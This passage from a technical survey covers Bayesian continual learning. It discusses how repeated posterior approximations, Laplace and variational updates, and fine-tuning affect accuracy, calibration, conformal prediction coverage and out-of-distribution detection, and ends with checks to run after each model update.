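Here $q_t$ is the approximate posterior after dataset $t$, and "proj" means finding the closest distribution of the permitted form. Any information that one projection discards is missing from every later prior.

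Even one projection can cause errors. Suppose a model has two weights with independent standard normal priors. The first dataset measures their sum as 2, with a noise variance of 0.01, and the second measures $w_1$ alone as 2, with the same noise variance. Exact updating gives posterior means of $w_1 = 1.98$ and $w_2 = 0.02$, which fit both measurements.

Now suppose the approximation treats the weights as independent. After the first dataset, it puts both weights near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and loses the information that one could rise if the other fell. The second dataset then moves $w_1$ only to 1.50 and leaves $w_2$ at 1.00. The sum is 2.49, so the model has partly forgotten the first measurement and only partly learned the second. It is also overconfident, since it gives the sum a standard deviation of only 0.12.

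### Variational continual learning

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, use this kind of independent approximation, with a separate Gaussian for each weight. For each new dataset, the method starts from the previous posterior and adjusts the means and variances to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}_t \mid w)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}\big)$$

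The first term rewards a good fit to the new data, and the second penalises departures from the previous posterior. If a weight had a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in that posterior, moving its mean by $\delta$ adds $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ to the penalty. The same move adds 10,000 times as much for a weight with a standard deviation of 0.01 as for one with a standard deviation of 1. As a result, weights that the old data determined precisely hardly move, but the others can still change to fit the new data.

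Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that repeated approximation may accumulate errors, so they also keep a coreset, a small sample of examples from each task. The program carries one posterior from step to step and updates it on all the data outside the coreset. To make predictions, it updates a copy of this posterior on the coreset, uses the copy, and then discards it. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) points out that this method counts no example twice.

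The method kept an average accuracy of 90% across ten versions of the handwritten digits, each with its own fixed shuffling of the pixels. Three related methods scored between 82% and 86%. A coreset of 200 images per task raised the method's accuracy to 93%, and one of 5,000 raised it to 95.5%.

The method also reached 97.0% accuracy on the five pairs of digits, but with a separate output layer, or head, for each pair. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, found that with one shared head the method barely improved on ordinary sequential training. In their class-incremental test, its accuracy was 33.0%, or 53.0% with a coreset. Much of its apparent ability to retain earlier learning therefore came from the separate heads.

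### The online Laplace approximation

Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, apply the Laplace approximation repeatedly to the whole network. They first train on the new data with a penalty for leaving the old mean $\mu_t$:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \arg\max_w \; \log p(\mathcal{D}_{t+1} \mid w) - \tfrac{1}{2}(w - \mu_t)^\top \Lambda_t\, (w - \mu_t)$$

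$\Lambda_t$ is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance. They then measure the curvature $H_{t+1}$ of the new data's loss at the new mean and add it to the precision:

$$\Lambda_{t+1} = \Lambda_t + \lambda H_{t+1}$$

Bayes' rule corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. Since curvature only adds to the precision, the posterior narrows with every dataset and the weights become harder to move.

A layer with 100 inputs and 100 units has 10,000 weights, so its full curvature matrix has 100 million entries. Many methods keep only the diagonal, which discards correlations between weights, as in the two-weight example. Ritter and colleagues instead use a Kronecker product of two 100-by-100 matrices, which needs only 20,000 numbers and preserves correlations within the layer.

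In their test on 50 shuffled versions of the digits, the Kronecker version kept an average accuracy above 90%, nearly as good as a network trained on all the data, and clearly beat the diagonal version. Recalculating the old curvatures at the latest weights made no significant difference, so the main loss in this test came from ignoring correlations.

The best value of $\lambda$ was 3. At 1, the network gradually forgot the first task, and at 100 it retained old tasks but learned new ones less well. Ritter and colleagues suggest that a best value far from 1 is a sign that the approximation misjudges the uncertainty. A value of 3 also counts each new example three times in the precision, which makes the posterior up to 1.7 times narrower. Like the step size for output-layer updates, a $\lambda$ chosen for accuracy can distort the uncertainty.

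### Would better inference prevent forgetting?

Kessler and colleagues tested whether crude approximations to the posterior cause the forgetting. They replaced the Gaussian posterior with samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and trained a network with ten hidden units on five two-class problems in a plane, one after another. With all the data at once, HMC reached 100% accuracy, so one posterior could solve every problem.

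Samples alone cannot serve as the next prior, because HMC needs a density it can evaluate and differentiate. Kessler and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples from each problem and used it as the prior for the next. The network still forgot earlier problems, and it did no better than variational continual learning with one head and worse than the version with separate heads.

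Their checks suggested that the HMC chains had converged, and samples from the mixture predicted the current problem as well as the original samples did. They concluded that the mixture had removed probability from weight settings that later problems needed. The experiment shows how hard it is to carry a neural network's posterior from one update to the next, but it does not show that exact updating causes forgetting, since each step involved an approximation.

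Kessler and colleagues also studied a simple model that estimates a single mean from noisy observations and can be updated exactly. When the first 110 observations centre on −1 and the next 110 on 1, the estimate ends near 0, which is wrong for both groups. With 20 observations from the first group and 200 from the second, it ends near 0.82. They conclude that a misspecified model, one that cannot represent the data, can forget even with exact inference, and that unbalanced data make this worse.

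The model in this example is also poorly calibrated. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the model's 95% interval contains about 83% of new observations from either group in the balanced case. In the unbalanced case, it contains 95% of observations from the larger, newer group but only 56% of those from the older one.

Retraining would not help here, because exact updating gives the same result in any order. The remedy is a model with a separate mean for each group. ProtoCL, by Kessler and colleagues, does this by representing each class as a Gaussian in the network's feature space. Bayes' rule updates the class means exactly, while ordinary training on new and stored images adjusts the features. With 200 stored images per task, ProtoCL was 93.7% accurate on the class-incremental digits. On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, its accuracy was only 24.0%.

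### Recalibrating after each step

These Bayesian experiments measured how much accuracy remained after the updates. The main studies of calibration over a sequence of updates use ordinary networks, so they show how calibration can fail but not how well a Bayesian network would stay calibrated.

Li and colleagues ran the first empirical study of calibration methods in continual learning. They trained networks on new data alone, with replay, which mixes in stored examples, or with DER++, which also stores the network's earlier logits. After each step they applied temperature scaling, fitted on held-out examples from either the newest data alone or both the newest data and earlier steps. The table shows the results after the last step for CIFAR-100, split into ten steps, and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images split into five. The accuracies were measured without recalibration.

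| Data | Training | Accuracy | ECE, no recalibration | ECE, newest examples | ECE, newest and stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | All data together | 64.4% | 0.146 | 0.078 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Replay | 40.4% | 0.384 | 0.237 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-100 | DER++ | 35.2% | 0.365 | 0.284 | 0.275 |
| CIFAR-100 | New data only | 7.9% | 0.724 | 0.671 | 0.613 |
| EuroSAT | All data together | 91.5% | 0.045 | 0.026 | – |
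| EuroSAT | Replay | 80.6% | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.082 |
| EuroSAT | DER++ | 77.4% | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.090 |
| EuroSAT | New data only | 19.8% | 0.766 | 0.763 | 0.746 |

Replay reduced forgetting but left the networks much worse calibrated than joint training did. Recalibrating on the newest examples alone made ECE worse on EuroSAT, but adding stored examples improved it. Calibration also improved for replay on CIFAR-100, but accuracy fell from 40.4% to 15.3%. Temperature scaling normally leaves accuracy unchanged, but Li and colleagues kept the new temperature during later training, where it could affect what the network learned.

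An average over all tasks can also hide harm to one of them. In *DATS*, Serra and Buettner (2025) trained a small ResNet with replay and found that it was much more confident on its newest classes than on older ones. The older classes, where accuracy had dropped, needed a higher temperature. Using a single temperature for all classes made the network underconfident on the newest ones.

Their method, distance-aware temperature scaling (DATS), varies the temperature with the distance between a class's average features and those of the newest classes. The table compares it with Li and colleagues' shared temperature. The last two columns give the change in ECE on the newest task, where a positive number means recalibration made calibration worse.

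| Data | Average ECE, none | Shared temperature | DATS | Newest task, shared | Newest task, DATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.308 | 0.122 | 0.088 | +0.077 | −0.023 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.076 | +0.064 | −0.013 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.381 | 0.145 | 0.118 | +0.072 | −0.027 |
| Blood cells | 0.165 | 0.099 | 0.099 | +0.125 | +0.002 |
| Skin lesions | 0.165 | 0.143 | 0.125 | +0.148 | −0.019 |

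On blood cells, the two methods had the same average ECE, but the shared temperature made the newest task's ECE worse by 0.125. DATS sets one temperature for a whole test set after estimating which classes it mostly contains. This suits tests that present one task at a time but may work less well on a stream that mixes old and new classes.

### Prediction sets that stop covering the answer

Conformal prediction, which Zhan and colleagues used for intervals, can also produce sets of possible labels. To get sets that contain the true label 90% of the time, a program scores each held-out example by $-\log p(\text{true label})$ and chooses a threshold so that about 90% of the scores are at or below it. With 200 examples, the threshold is the 181st smallest score. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold corresponds to a probability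 of 0.05, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.05.

As with intervals, the guarantee holds only if the held-out and new examples come from the same source and are scored by the same model. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the guarantee no longer holds for an old threshold. For example, a true label whose probability falls from 0.06 to 0.04 drops out of the set, even if the model's top answer stays the same.

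*Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, April 2026) measured this effect in five language models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, none of them Bayesian. Each model was fine-tuned on sequences of tasks, with the thresholds kept as they were before fine-tuning. Over seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, coverage (the share of sets that contained the true label) fell by an average of 20.6 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 5.4. In the most extreme case, coverage for Llama-3 8B fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

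Some of the individual drops are less surprising than they look. After Pythia-1.4B trained on the sentiment of film reviews, its coverage on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 0.87 to 0.34. Its accuracy on MNLI changed by only two points, but it had started at 30%, which is no better than guessing among the three possible answers.

Preserving accuracy did not preserve coverage. Shihab and colleagues applied ten continual-learning methods to Llama-3 8B on a mixed sequence, and coverage still fell by 22 to 30 points. With replay of 5% of the old data, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, but coverage fell by 22.8.

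Their remedy is to store 200 held-out examples from each task and never train on them. After every update, the current model scores these examples again and the program sets a new threshold for each task. On the same model and sequence, the loss of coverage depended on how the thresholds were set:

| Method | Loss of coverage |
|---|---|
| Old thresholds | 33.1 points |
| One threshold from the latest task | 12.8 points |
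| Separate temperature for each task | 11.4 points |
| One threshold from all stored examples | 5.6 points |
| Separate threshold for each task, 200 examples | 1.8 points |
| Separate threshold for each task, 1,000 fresh examples | 1.1 points |

With 200 examples, coverage varies by about two points by chance, so little avoidable loss remains. A shared threshold can give the right coverage on average but too much on one task and too little on another. Separate thresholds avoid this, but they require identifying which task each input belongs to. Coverage also doesn't measure how large the sets are, and a set of every label always includes the correct one but is useless.

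The same procedure could be repeated after each update of a Bayesian network, since it needs only the predicted probabilities. It would correct the sets' coverage for tasks with stored examples, but it would give no guarantee for unfamiliar inputs.

### When the unfamiliar becomes familiar

Repeated updates complicate out-of-distribution (OOD) detection because they change which inputs count as OOD. A network trained only on cats and dogs should flag a horse, but it should stop doing so once it has learned horses. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) makes the same point about data from other tasks, which no longer count as OOD once the network has trained on them.

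An OOD test will penalise learning if it still counts a class as OOD after the network has learned it. Suppose half of the OOD images show horses and half show trucks, and the AUROC is 0.9 for each. After the network learns horses, the AUROC for horses should fall to about 0.5. The combined AUROC then drops to about 0.7, although the network detects trucks as well as before.

Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, handle this by testing before each step, counting all the classes learned so far as familiar and those about to arrive as OOD. Using renditions of ImageNet classes split into five tasks, they found many more false alarms on old classes than on recently learned ones. They reduced this bias with a non-Bayesian method, an output layer that responds more narrowly in regions associated with older classes.

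In *OpenCIL*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem when they combined four class-incremental methods with 15 detectors, again without Bayesian networks. With one of those methods on CIFAR-100, the AUROC of four representative detectors fell as the number of steps grew. The network had become less confident about old classes but remained overconfident about many OOD images, so its confidence scores for the two groups overlapped more. Forgetting can therefore harm detection even if the scores for OOD images do not change.

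In a data-stream example by Hofman and colleagues, uncertainty changed as one would want. When the inputs suddenly moved to a new region, epistemic uncertainty rose briefly, then fell as the model learned about that region. Aleatoric uncertainty stayed high because the labels there were noisy. However, the model was an adaptive random forest (a collection of decision trees) rather than a Bayesian neural network, and the example includes no AUROC.

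No study appears to have tracked OOD detection through a long sequence of updates for Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles or SNGP. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) provides the nearest evidence on dropout, using an agent that learns from a changing stream of its own experience. Dropout's uncertainty did not fall during training and was not reliably higher on OOD inputs, even when the network learned its dropout rate. The paper does not establish whether this is a general weakness or a result of the environments it used.

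Based on the arithmetic, repeated output-layer updates appear to reduce uncertainty gradually. In the earlier example with two features, one update reduced the variance for an unfamiliar input with features (0.8, 0.6) from 1 to 0.88. Enough further examples with features (1, 0) would reduce it to 0.36, although none of them would resemble that input. Discounting old evidence limits this decline, but it also makes the network forget what it learned earlier.

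### What to check after each update

Calibration must be measured separately on old and new data. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.8 on every image, and is right on 65% of old images and 95% of new ones. With equal numbers of each, the combined ECE is 0, but the ECE is 0.15 on either group alone. The examples used to measure calibration must be kept out of training, and each group needs enough of them for its ECE to be estimated reliably.

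Measuring detection requires a fixed set of OOD images from classes that the network will never learn, so that AUROC values can be compared across updates. Classes that the network will learn later belong in a separate set, and each should be removed once training on it begins. Recording the average uncertainty of familiar and unfamiliar images separately also helps. If the AUROC falls, these averages show whether the network has forgotten old classes or become too confident about unfamiliar ones.

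Finally, a network retrained on all the data is the standard for judging the updated network's accuracy, calibration and detection. Updating is meant to avoid retraining every time, but retraining occasionally shows whether the gap between the two networks is growing. A growing gap suggests that approximation errors are accumulating. If the retrained network has the same fault as the updated one, as it would in Kessler and colleagues' one-mean example, the model itself needs to change.
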